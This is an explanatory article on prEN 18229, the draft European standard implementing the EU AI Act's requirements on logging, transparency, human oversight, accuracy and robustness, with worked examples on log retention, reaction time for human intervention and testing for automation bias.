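# prEN 18229, the draft European standard on AI logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness

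## What is prEN 18229, and what is it for?

prEN 18229, "AI trustworthiness framework", is a draft European standard for artificial intelligence systems. It deals with logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and its purpose is to give companies a detailed way to meet what the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires on those subjects. CEN and CENELEC, two of the three organisations that the EU recognises as makers of European standards, set up a joint technical committee on artificial intelligence, JTC 21, in June 2021. The committee's Working Group 4 writes prEN 18229. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft that CEN and CENELEC have not adopted.

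In public records from autumn 2026, every part of prEN 18229 was still a draft or a project. Part 1, on logging, went out for comment in May 2026. The cover of the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), carries a warning that the document "is not a European Standard" and may change without notice. Part 3, on human oversight, went out for comment in August. The German standards body, DIN, gave German readers until 7 October 2026 to comment, according to its catalogue entry, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

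The draft mainly addresses providers, the AI Act's term for those who develop an AI system, or have it developed, and place it on the market or put it into service under their own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system under their own authority, except in personal non-professional activity. The Act's detailed product requirements apply only to high-risk AI systems. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI components in robot-assisted surgery.

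### How a harmonised standard works

Like EU product-safety law, the AI Act states requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to standards. Article 15, for instance, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. Harmonised standards fill such gaps. A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards organisation writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law.

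prEN 18229 gains its legal effect when the European Commission cites it by publishing a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity is limited to those requirements, so a standard that deals only with logging gives a provider no presumption on human oversight. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, the presumption moves the burden of proof to public authorities, who would have to disprove conformity. A Commission reply published by the European Ombudsman makes a stronger claim, that manufacturers relying on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant". The FAQ's account is more exact, because authorities can rebut the presumption.

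Using a harmonised standard is voluntary. A provider may meet the Act's requirements in another way, but must then show that its method complies without the presumption of conformity. Because the presumption depends on the standard being cited, a provider who follows prEN 18229 today does not gain it, even if the final text closely resembles the draft. The catalogue entry for Part 1, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, accordingly has the label "Not Harmonized".

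### The articles behind the draft

Four articles of the AI Act set the requirements that prEN 18229 is meant to turn into specifications.

- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification (RBI), which means identifying people, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database, the article adds a minimum list of what to record.
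- Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions for use that cover, among other things, the system's capabilities and limitations.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), override a result and stop the system.
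- Article 15 requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the life of the system. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and the system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies.

### What the Commission requested

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on these matters on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. The catalogue number of that request is M/593. It covers ten subjects. For eight of them, the titles in a July 2026 data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), show which document answers each. For accuracy and robustness, the project register of the German standards body, DIN, supplies the answer:

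1. risk management systems (prEN 18228)
2. governance and quality of datasets (prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias)
3. record keeping through logging (prEN 18229)
4. transparency and information for users (prEN 18229)
5. human oversight (prEN 18229)
6. accuracy (prEN 18229)
7. robustness (prEN 18229)
8. cybersecurity (prEN 18282)
9. quality management for providers, including monitoring after a system reaches the market (EN 18286)
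10. conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system complies (prEN 18285)

So prEN 18229 answers half of the list, items 3 to 7.

In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request, M/593, with a new version, M/613. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) repealed the 2023 decision, although CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls M/613 an amendment. The ten subjects stayed the same, but M/593 was based on the Commission's proposal for an AI Act, while M/613 refers to the articles that the legislators adopted. M/613 ties logging to Article 12, transparency to Article 13, human oversight to Article 14, accuracy to Article 15(3) and robustness to Article 15(4). It also requires CEN and CENELEC to report on progress every three months.

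Sources give different dates for the new deadline. The decision sets it at 31 August 2025, only ten weeks after its signature. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) reproduces slides from the JTC 21 secretariat that give April 2025 as the original deadline and August 2026 as the new one. prEN 18229 has missed all of these dates. The request expires on 28 February 2027.

M/613 also requires the standards that cover accuracy to define accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for. Statistical accuracy, such as the share of correct classifications, is only one possible measure of this. Where appropriate, the standards must include test methods and criteria that an outsider can verify objectively, so general principles alone would not satisfy the request.

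### The parts

| Part | Subject | Article of the AI Act | Item in the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | 3 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | 4 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | 5 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | 15(3) | 6 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | 15(4) | 7 |

Robustness has its own part, although many public lists omit it. The Luxembourg data sheet of July 2026 stops at Part 3. DIN's project register lists Part 4, "Accuracy", and Part 5, "Robustness", both with a project start date of 4 August 2026. The entry for Part 5 gives a title but no scope. According to the *AI trustworthiness framework* page of StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project that supports standards experts, Part 4 is to provide "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance for accuracy of AI systems", the same wording that Parts 1 and 2 use for their own subjects.

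Older documents number the parts differently, which can mislead readers. In February 2026, ETUC's newsletter on the committee's work, *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), still described only two parts. Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. An accuracy guide from AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency for AI, cites Part 2 under that old title. DIN's entry for Part 2 also has the old title, but the scope below it concerns transparency.

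### From draft to Official Journal

Annex ZA is a table that links the clauses of a standard to the articles of the law they cover, and the committee adds it while still drafting the standard. M/613 requires the annex, which must state what is missing if the standard covers a requirement only in part. Providers will therefore use it to see how far the presumption of conformity extends. The enquiry draft of Part 1 already has an Annex ZA for the AI Act.

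Next, in the HAS (harmonised standards) assessment, the Commission checks whether the draft is fit for citation as a harmonised standard. ETUC reported that Working Group 4 had sent the Commission its text on logging, transparency and oversight before the enquiry, and was about to send the text on accuracy and robustness. Commission officials also attend JTC 21's meetings as observers, but do not take part in drafting.

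The enquiry is the public stage. National standards bodies have twelve weeks to collect comments on the draft in their own countries and vote on it, according to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Leon Smith's commentary on the quality management draft. The result depends on how many national members approve and the population they represent. The committee then works through the comments, and a formal vote of the national bodies normally decides whether the revised text becomes a European standard. If it does, the national bodies of 34 countries, including non-EU members such as Norway, Türkiye and the United Kingdom, must adopt it unchanged as a national standard.

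Adoption of the standard does not by itself give a presumption of conformity. The Commission first reviews the substance of the published standard, and adopts a decision citing it in the Official Journal only if it is satisfied.

EN 18286, on quality management, is so far the only AI Act standard to have completed every step from enquiry to citation. Its enquiry opened on 30 October 2025. The draft failed on both the count of members and the population measure, and drew 1,288 comments. The committee revised it, and the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) catalogue entry. At the end of July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it as the first published standard in support of the Act. Its citation, through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital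 Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

EN 18286 took eleven and a half months to go from the opening of its enquiry to citation, despite a failed vote. The enquiry on Part 1 of prEN 18229 began on 28 May 2026, so at the same pace it would be cited around mid-May 2027. One case is weak evidence for a forecast, and Parts 4 and 5 started later.

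### What prEN 18229 leaves to other standards

The Commission wanted the standards to form one system, and the draft of prEN 18229 Part 1 lists prEN 18228, EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 24970 as normative references. This means that some or all of their content is also a requirement of Part 1.

prEN 18228 covers risk management, the subject of Article 9. It sets out how a provider identifies risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them and judges whether what remains is acceptable. That work has to come before much of prEN 18229 can apply, because a provider cannot decide which events deserve a log entry without knowing what could go wrong. prEN 18228 is itself unfinished. Its draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to enquiry in the same month as Part 1.

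EN 18286 applies to the organisation that provides the AI system. It covers the procedures and responsibilities through which the provider keeps its products compliant, as Article 17 requires. In M/613, the Commission also looks to this quality management standard in particular to cover technical documentation under Article 11, for which it requested no separate standard.

The division between prEN 18229 and ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, is less clear. ISO/IEC 24970 describes common logging capabilities and an information model, which is a shared structure for recording events. Part 1 of prEN 18229 starts with the AI Act's purposes for logging and then identifies the events that serve them. Both texts support Article 12, as *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) pointed out when neither was final. ETUC expected ISO/IEC 24970 to support that article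 "at least in part", provided the Commission assesses it positively.

ISO/IEC 12792, published in 2025, offers similar groundwork for transparency. NISO's *New and Emerging Specs & Standards (December 2025)* (2025) reproduces its scope, which describes a taxonomy of information elements that helps people identify what different parties need to know about an AI system. The taxonomy gives a provider names and categories for that information, but Part 2 addresses which of it a deployer must receive under Article 13.

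M/613 allows CEN and CENELEC to build on international standards only where they are compatible with the purpose and approach of the AI Act. The European Commission gives the example of ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard for AI management systems. Its goals and definitions did not match the quality management system that the Act requires, which is why EN 18286 exists.

Under M/613, a standard also cannot claim to cover a legal requirement merely by referring to another standard that addresses it. Part 1 can therefore refer providers to prEN 18228 for risk management, but conforming to Part 1 would not create a presumption of conformity with Article 9. A provider who wants the presumption for all the requirements on a high-risk system will need to conform to the whole set of standards, each of which must be cited in the Official Journal.

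### When the duties apply

Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, must now comply from 2 December 2027. AI in certain products already covered by EU product legislation, such as medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028. Articles 12 to 15 will bind providers from those dates even if the Commission has not cited any part of prEN 18229 by then.

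## What would the draft require on logging?

Part 1 of prEN 18229 would turn Article 12's short duty to keep logs into a procedure. The provider would work out what could go wrong with the system, use that to decide how much the logs must show, choose which events to record, and later review that choice. A free sample covers roughly the first half of CEN-CENELEC's May 2026 draft, which is about 21 pages long, and includes the definitions and the basic duty to log. The sample ends in the first row of Table 1, in clause 5.2, and only the headings are public after that. DIN sells the full text from €90.50.

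### What counts as an event

The draft defines an event as any change of state or circumstances over time. Clause 5.1's examples are a new sensor reading, a jump in processor use, a fall in prediction accuracy, a change in security status and a decline in data quality.

A note extends the definition of an event to include an expected change that does not occur. For example, if a hospital system should receive a patient's pulse every minute and one reading fails to arrive, the missing reading is an event. To log it, the developer has to specify in advance when a reading is due.

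The draft defines "event" so broadly that a running system produces events constantly, and no provider could store them all. Clause 5.1 therefore describes logs as recording events "according to pre-defined criteria". Most of what follows in the draft concerns those criteria.

The draft is less clear about when logging should start. Clause 5.2.1 requires systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life cycle, which the draft defines as starting at inception, before any software exists to record events. A later heading mentions "life cycle coverage", so the full text may address this.

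### What the logs must make it possible to reconstruct

Traceability is the ability to trace an AI system and its history, including how people specified, developed, tested, operated and retired it. CEN-CENELEC's draft takes this definition from EN 18286, the quality management standard, and adds a narrower one for Article 12. Under that article, someone must be able to reconstruct from the automatic logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can verify that the system ran as the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

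This definition tests conformity and does not require the logs to show why the system produced a particular output. A medical triage tool could meet both conditions and still give bad advice because the approved version was faulty. Logs that meet only this definition would show that the right software was running, but might contain little information about the harm it did. The draft covers harm separately, through the purposes of logging and the provider's risk analysis.

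### The four purposes

Clause 5.2.1 lists four purposes that the logging capabilities must serve. They closely follow the EU AI Act's *Article 12*.

| Purpose in clause 5.2.1 | Counterpart in Article 12 |
|---|---|
| Identify situations that can lead to the system presenting a risk or to a substantial modification | The same purpose, with "presenting a risk" tied to Article 79(1) |
| Facilitate post-market monitoring, the provider's tracking of a system after its release | The same purpose, tied to Article 72 |
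| Let deployers monitor the system's operation | The same purpose, tied to Article 26(5) |
| Meet the specific requirements for remote biometric identification (RBI) | A separate paragraph with a minimum list of records |

The list itself adds almost nothing to the law, but the definitions of its terms add more. A system "presenting a risk" is one that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights more than is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose. According to a note in the draft, the provider may not have identified such risks before the system reaches the market. A provider who logged only the signs of known dangers could therefore miss events that the law covers.

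A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A planned update covered by that assessment would not count.

### Setting the level of traceability

The EU AI Act calls for a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system" but gives no method for determining it. Clause 5.2.2 provides one, which is the main addition in the public part of the draft. The provider must determine the level and must evaluate the hazardous situations it has identified against the questions in Table 1. The answers determine which additional requirements apply. A hazardous situation is one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a potential source of harm.

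Under the visible row of the table, if the harm associated with any identified hazardous situation is irreversible, the provider must ensure that logs remain available until people can identify the harm and attribute it. The public sample ends mid-sentence, before specifying what they must attribute the harm to, which is probably the AI system.

The row links the log retention period to the time it takes to discover harm. Staff may notice within hours that a dosing system has given a patient too much of a drug, but if a system wrongly lowers people's credit scores, the pattern may take a year to appear, and its logs would have to be kept at least that long. The word "any" means that a single hazardous situation with irreversible harm is enough to trigger the requirement.

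The draft's list of definitions does not include "irreversible", although much depends on what the word means. Death and permanent injury clearly qualify. A lost job or a refused loan is harder to classify, because money can compensate for some of the damage but cannot restore the opportunity. The definition of harm does include interference with fundamental rights, even if the interference is intangible or the person affected is unaware of it. A provider therefore cannot dismiss a rejected applicant's loss just because the applicant never noticed it.

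### The clauses known only by their headings

The contents list of CEN-CENELEC's draft shows how the procedure continues.

- Clause 5.3 contains requirements for identifying the events to log. One of its two subclauses is on "continual reassessment", so the provider's first choice of events is not meant to be final.
- Clause 5.4 covers implementation: storage and retention, protection of the logs, life cycle coverage and privacy.
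- Clause 5.5 sets out the events to log. Two subclauses concern events that help to analyse hazardous situations. Others cover signs of a substantial modification, post-market monitoring, and the deployer's own monitoring.
- Clause 5.6 adds requirements for RBI systems.
- Clause 6 concerns what the provider must write about logging in the technical documentation and the instructions for use.

For many providers, the most useful part of CEN-CENELEC's draft will be Table 2, "Summary of events to log". DIN publishes the draft's list of tables, which includes this title, but the table's contents are not public.

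Judging by the page numbers, all of clause 5.4 fits on a single page, which it shares with the start of clause 5.5, while the RBI clause runs over about three. The draft's rules on storage, retention, protection and privacy are therefore probably brief, and providers may have to look to other standards and data protection law for the detail.

### Extra records for remote biometric identification

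According to *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German electrical engineering association VDE, Article 12 requires RBI systems to record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Clause 5.6 has a subclause for each of these.

The draft defines "operational use" as a continuous period in which the system is active and identifying people. A camera system that runs without a break for six hours therefore has one period of use, however many faces it checks.

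The draft also distinguishes between two kinds of search. In "one-to-many" identification, police might compare a suspect's photograph with a database of known criminals. In "many-to-one" identification, a system compares the faces of people passing by with a watchlist. Logs of many-to-one searches could contain more personal data, because the system takes in the face of everyone who walks past the camera rather than a single image of a suspect. The Act's minimum covers only inputs that led to a match, so it does not oblige a provider to log the other faces. Whether clause 5.6 goes further is not public.

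The numbering of these subclauses varies between copies of the draft, so anyone citing them may want to check which copy they have. The contents list that DIN publishes for CEN-CENELEC's draft has no heading for the reference database, so "Input data" is 5.6.3 there and 5.6.4 in the other list. Article 12 requires a record of the database whether or not it has its own heading.

### How Part 1 depends on unfinished standards

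Part 1 relies on ISO/IEC 24970 for general logging techniques and on prEN 18228 for risk management. Neither standard was final when the draft cited it. Smith attributes the split between international and European texts to the 1991 Vienna Agreement, under which ISO and CEN avoid developing the same standard twice.

Under a November 2025 version of ISO/IEC 24970, which iTeh Standards publishes in part, a log entry can include the time, the component or person it came from, a code for the event type, the data itself and a severity level. Timestamps must be as accurate as the type of event and the system's purpose require. Entries should follow the order of the events where feasible.

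The draft also describes triggers, the events that cause a system to write a log entry. Some come from ordinary operation, such as a software error, an unusual input or a user's request. Others come from automated monitoring, which may detect unwanted bias, an attack or model drift (a gradual change in how well a model fits the data it receives). The rest come from human oversight, such as when an operator intervenes. According to VDE, the log entry for an error must include the error code, its severity and the steps taken to recover, including failed retries and any escalation to a person.

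The draft that iTeh Standards publishes requires the provider to justify its choices in the technical documentation. The provider must explain the criteria for selecting events, the precision of timestamps and any limits on storage, and describe how the system handles failures, such as a full log memory. The introduction says that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running", which is a good reason for the continual reassessment in clause 5.3 of Part 1. It also warns that logging costs money and can slow a system down.

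ISO/IEC 24970 would not be enough by itself to meet Article 12. Its clause on recording events covers risk and the monitoring of products in use but does not mention substantial modifications, and its contents list has no clause on remote biometric identification. It also lets the provider choose a risk management standard, giving prEN 18228 and ISO/IEC 23894 as examples. Part 1 removes that choice by making prEN 18228 a normative reference.

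This dependence makes it hard for a provider to settle a logging design. The questions in Table 1 apply to hazardous situations that the provider has already identified, and the definitions of harm, hazard and hazardous situation all come from prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's draft on risk management. If the committee changes those definitions after the enquiry on that draft, the answers in Table 1 could change, and so could the retention period. ISO/IEC 24970 is closer to completion. It had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still lists it as a final draft. However, the published extract is from the earlier version, not the later one that Part 1 refers to.

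Part 1 has a dash where the year of each cited standard would go. If the final text gives a year, only that edition will apply. Otherwise the latest edition will apply, so a revision of ISO/IEC 24970 could change what Part 1 requires even if the text of Part 1 stays the same.

### An illustration: recruitment screening

The following example does not come from the draft. A company sells software that scores job applications and rejects those below a threshold. An employer uses it throughout 2028. In January 2029 the employer reviews the year's hiring and finds that the software rejected far more applicants with career breaks, most of them women, than similarly qualified applicants without them. The investigation takes three months.

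The provider had identified this hazardous situation in its risk analysis: applicants exposed to biased scoring, with discrimination as the harm. It judged the harm irreversible, because the employer fills the posts long before anyone notices the pattern. It might have chosen these events:

| Event to log | Purpose | Use in the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| The software scores an application (time, coded applicant number, software version, score, threshold, result) | Identify a risk | Shows which rejections came from the software |
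| Someone changes the model or the threshold | Identify a substantial modification | Shows whether the bias began with a change |
| The weekly rejection rate moves outside a set range | Post-market monitoring | Shows when the provider could have noticed |
| A recruiter overrides a rejection | Monitoring by the deployer | Separates human decisions from automatic ones |
| A recruiter fails to review a borderline application by the deadline | Monitoring by the deployer | Shows where human review did not happen |

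The last event is an expected change that does not occur. The purpose concerning RBI does not apply here.

Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. If the companies kept the logs for only six months, the entries for a rejection on 10 January 2028 would be gone by mid-July. By the time the review began in January 2029, about half of the year's records would be gone.

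Under the visible row of Table 1, the logs would have to be kept until people could identify the harm and attribute it. For the earliest rejections, this means twelve months until the annual review plus three for the investigation, or fifteen in total. The record of changes to the model would also have to be kept that long, because without it nobody could tell which version rejected whom. If the employer stores the logs on its own servers, the provider would also need to state the fifteen-month period in the instructions for use.

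### Long retention and data protection

Fifteen months of scored applications contain a lot of personal data, which EU data protection law allows organisations to keep only for as long as they need it. Article 19's six-month minimum therefore does not apply where other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. According to VDE's summary of ISO/IEC 24970, only logs required for regulatory or legal purposes should go into long-term storage, and outside parties may receive logs only if they can guarantee to store them securely and delete them when no longer needed.

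The provider can meet both demands if it can justify the retention period. A documented answer in Table 1 would give a specific reason for keeping the recruitment logs for fifteen months, but it would not justify keeping them indefinitely or storing full CVs where a score and a few coded attributes would be enough.

CEN-CENELEC's draft defines de-identification, the process of breaking the link between data and the person it concerns, and the heading of clause 5.4.3 mentions privacy. But removing identities is difficult because an investigator who wants to detect discrimination needs to know which applicants had career breaks or were women, and an employer who wants to offer redress needs to find those applicants again. The provider could replace names with codes and store the key separately. The coded records would remain personal data for whoever holds the key, so the limit on retention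 would still apply.

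## What would it require on human oversight, transparency, accuracy and robustness?

The parts of prEN 18229 that don't cover logging deal with how people understand and control an AI system, and with how well it works. Less of their text is public than of the logging part. For Part 3, on human oversight, DIN publishes the contents list of CEN-CENELEC's draft and sells the full text from €105.20. BSI, the British standards body, also had a consultation page with a link for reading the draft and commenting on it. The requirements in Parts 2, 4 and 5 are not public.

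### Oversight starts with the time available

The headings in Part 3 show which subjects the draft covers, but not how strict it is. Clause 5.2, "Risk-management integration", covers identifying risk scenarios, then the "reaction timeframe", then selecting and documenting measures. This order suggests that the provider works out how the system could cause harm, estimates how long a person would have to prevent it, and chooses a form of oversight that is fast enough. The scenarios probably come from the provider's risk management, because DIN's contents list for prEN 18228 has a clause on identifying "hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations".

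Clause 5.3 then sets out three categories of measure. The draft's definitions are not public, but the ordinary meanings are fairly clear:

- Retrospective review: people examine outputs after the system has produced them.
- Alert-triggered intervention: the system calls a person when something needs attention.
- Continuous monitoring: a person watches the system the whole time it runs.

Most of the other clauses correspond to a rule in Article 14.

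| Clause in Part 3 | Closest rule in Article 14 |
|---|---|
| 5.2 Risk-management integration | 14(2) and 14(3): reduce risks, with measures that suit the risks, the system's autonomy and its context |
| 5.4 Deployer-implemented measures | 14(3)(b): the provider may identify measures for the deployer to carry out |
| 5.5 Automation bias and human factors | 14(4)(b): overseers can stay aware of automation bias |
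| 5.6 Interpretation of outputs | 14(4)(a) and (c): overseers can understand the system and interpret its output |
| 5.7 Intervention functions | 14(4)(d) and (e): overseers can reject an output or stop the system |
| 5.8 RBI systems | 14(5): two people verify each match |

Clause 5.3 has no direct counterpart in Article 14. Article 14 divides measures by whether the provider or the deployer puts them in place, while clause 5.3 divides them by when a person gets involved. Article 14 also does not mention reaction time.

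An example that is not from the draft shows why reaction time matters. A bank's software refuses a mortgage application, and the applicant will lose the house in three weeks without a loan. A loan officer who reviews refusals every week could still reverse the decision in time, but a monthly review might come too late.

People have far less time to stop an AI-guided forklift. Suppose it is four seconds away from hitting a worker and needs one and a half seconds to brake, which leaves two and a half seconds for someone to react. Alerting a supervisor in a control room would not be enough, because the supervisor might need five seconds to respond, find the right screen and understand it. An operator who is already watching, with a hand on the stop button, might react in one and a half seconds, so continuous monitoring could work, but only while the operator is paying attention. If the forklift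 were two seconds away, half a second would remain, and nobody could rely on a person to stop it.

### When a person cannot step in

Clause 5.2.4, "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", covers such cases. Article 14 requires built-in measures only "when technically feasible", but does not specify what a provider must do when they are not feasible. For the forklift, the obvious substitute is an automatic emergency stop, after which a person decides whether the machine may restart.

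AESIA (2025) advises, in a non-binding guide to human oversight, that the less a person can oversee a system, the more verification and governance it needs. Clause 5.2.4 might require something similar, or it might only require the provider to document why real-time intervention is impossible. Under the weaker version, a provider could avoid providing for human control simply by making a system faster.

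The next heading, "Overload and conflict", presumably concerns the limits of human attention. A person who receives 300 alerts in an eight-hour shift has about a minute and a half for each. If a proper check takes two minutes, oversight will fail even though every alert works. "Conflict" is less clear and could mean contradictory alerts, disagreement between overseers, or a clash with an overseer's other duties.

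### Measures left to the deployer

Clause 5.4 appears to restrict a provider's ability to leave a dangerous fault in its product and tell the deployer's staff to watch for it. Its subclauses cover the conditions for measures that the deployer carries out, "limitations on residual risk", and notifications that the deployer sets up.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a provider has taken its measures. The heading could mean a limit on the risk that a provider may leave for deployers to manage, or a limit on how far a provider may count the deployer's measures when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Either limit would add to Article 14, which allows built-in measures, deployer measures or both.

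Under Article 26, according to VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), deployers must follow the instructions for use, assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise. But a provider cannot check before a sale whether a hospital, for example, will have enough trained staff on a night shift. VDE expected the earlier combined draft to cover what the instructions for use say about the overseers' competence, and clause 6.1 of Part 3 may now do so.

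### Disregard, override, reverse and stop

Clause 5.7 gives a separate subclause to each of the functions "disregard", "override" and "reverse", which Article 14(4)(d) names together. In the mortgage example, a loan officer could disregard the software's refusal and assess the application independently, override it by entering an approval, or reverse it after the bank has sent the refusal. Reversal is the hardest to guarantee because software can correct a record but can't undo effects such as those of a drug a patient has already received.

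The fourth function, "safe state transition", corresponds to Article 14(4)(e), which calls for a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. Cutting the power may not achieve this. An insulin pump, one of AESIA's examples, can endanger the patient as much by stopping delivery as by delivering too much. A safer state might be a fixed dose that a doctor has set in advance. Because safe states differ so much between products, a standard for all sectors can require the provider to define and test one but can hardly specify what that state should be.

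### Two independent reviewers for biometric matches

For RBI systems, Article 14(5) forbids the deployer from acting on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. CEN-CENELEC's heading for clause 5.8.1, "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", suggests that the software would have to withhold a match until the reviewers have checked it. This would be stronger than an instruction, which staff could ignore under pressure.

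Clause 5.8.3 covers "manual reviewer independence mechanisms", which would help specify what the word "separately" in the Act requires in practice. If each reviewer wrongly confirms one in ten false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm only one in a hundred. If the second reviewer always follows the first one's verdict, the rate stays at one in ten. Hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer would help, although two people looking at the same blurred photograph may still make the same mistake. The logs that Part 1 requires could later show who reviewed a match.

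EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The draft's contents list has no heading for this exception. A provider that sells the same system to police forces and private companies will need to know whether it may let some customers switch off the block that enforces the rule.

### Can a standard check that oversight works?

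It is easier to check that a stop button exists than that someone will press it at the right moment. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) places methods of testing oversight on a scale from checklists to experiments.

An auditor using a checklist might ask whether overseers have had adequate training, know about automation bias and have a stop button. This is cheap and resembles the way auditors already check other products. But a system could pass every item while its overseers miss most of its errors. An auditor could also always add more items, such as the overseers' skills or the maximum length of a shift, so it is unclear when the list would be complete. How often auditors should repeat the check is also unclear.

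An experiment would measure the result directly. Overseers would monitor the system for a set period, and researchers would record whether they noticed faulty outputs, intervened when necessary and corrected the errors accurately. These studies are expensive and need specialists in fields such as psychology. Findings from a hospital may not hold in a bank, and they may become outdated after a software update or a change of staff.

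Both methods are hard to apply where there is no agreed right answer. To test whether overseers catch unfair outputs, someone must first choose between definitions of fairness that no system can satisfy all at once. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. Their position paper reports no experiment, so it does not show how often a checklist would mislead. But it makes a strong case that if a standard is vague and lacks testable criteria, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that its arrangement was the best possible.

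Much of Part 3, such as the clauses on training material, intervention functions and documentation, looks suited to a checklist. The main sign of an experimental approach is clause 5.5.2, "Testing for automation bias". This would go further than Article 14, which only requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. People who know about the bias may still give in to it. However, clause 5.5 takes up less than a page of the draft, so it is unlikely to contain a detailed test procedure.

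AESIA's guide recommends one possible method, a "forced error mode" in which the system makes deliberate mistakes to test whether its users trust it too much. Suppose a provider plants 40 wrong recommendations among 1,000 test cases, and the reviewers accept 18 of them. Some of those cases may be difficult even without a wrong recommendation, so a second group judges the same 40 cases without seeing any recommendation, and gets 6 wrong. The difference of 12 cases, or 30% of the planted errors, is an estimate of how many mistakes were caused by relying on the system. The provider should run the test on copies of real cases, so that the planted errors don't harm anyone.

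A standard could prescribe such a test, including the comparison group, and still leave the provider to justify the pass mark. That would come closer to meeting the Commission's demand for criteria that outsiders can verify than a requirement to "consider" automation bias. The international standard ISO/IEC 42105 is unlikely to prescribe such a test, because ETUC describes it as guidance on human control and monitoring. Portail Qualité still listed it as under development in July 2026.

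### Transparency: what a deployer needs to know

Overseers can only correct a system if they understand it, and Part 2 addresses that need. DIN's register lists the German edition of CEN-CENELEC's draft of Part 2 with a date of January 2027. The German edition of Part 3 came out about a month before its cover date, so that of Part 2 could appear in December 2026.

Article 13(3) already lists what the instructions for use must contain. Part 2 mainly still has to specify how much detail is enough, since a provider could describe a system's "limitations" in one sentence or in fifty pages. ISO/IEC 12792, the international standard that classifies information about AI systems, could supply a common structure. The contents list of its 2024 draft, in ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), has headings that match many of the items in Article 13.

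| Information that Article 13 requires | Heading in the draft of ISO/IEC 12792 |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Intended purposes |
| Capabilities and limitations | Capabilities; functional limitations |
| Foreseeable misuse that could create risks | Precluded uses (a partial match) |
| Specifications for input data | Expected inputs and outputs |
| Accuracy and robustness | Quality and performance |
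| Human oversight measures | Human factors (a partial match) |
| How to collect, store and interpret logs | Logging and storing |

A provider of recruitment software could use these headings to organise its instructions. Under "precluded uses", it might state that employers must not use the scores to decide whom to dismiss. If other providers used the same headings, employers could compare products more easily.

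However, the taxonomy does not fully match Article 13. Some of its headings, such as labour practices and the environmental context, go beyond the article, but none of the system-level headings mentions how well a system performs for particular groups of people, which Article 13 requires providers to state where appropriate. For the recruitment software, that performance may be the most important fact in the instructions.

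While Part 2 is unfinished, AESIA recommends that a system's explanations use language suited to each reader, move from general information to the particular case, and include counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the result. In AESIA's example of a system that grants social aid, a family whose application fails should learn under what conditions it would have succeeded. This goes beyond Article 13, which covers information for deployers, not for the people affected by their decisions.

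### Accuracy: why there can be no single pass mark

A text on accuracy and robustness exists, but drafts in progress are confidential. ETUC reported that on 28 and 30 January 2026, Working Group 4 reviewed the last requests for changes to a combined draft. The final standard is unlikely to set one minimum figure for all high-risk systems.

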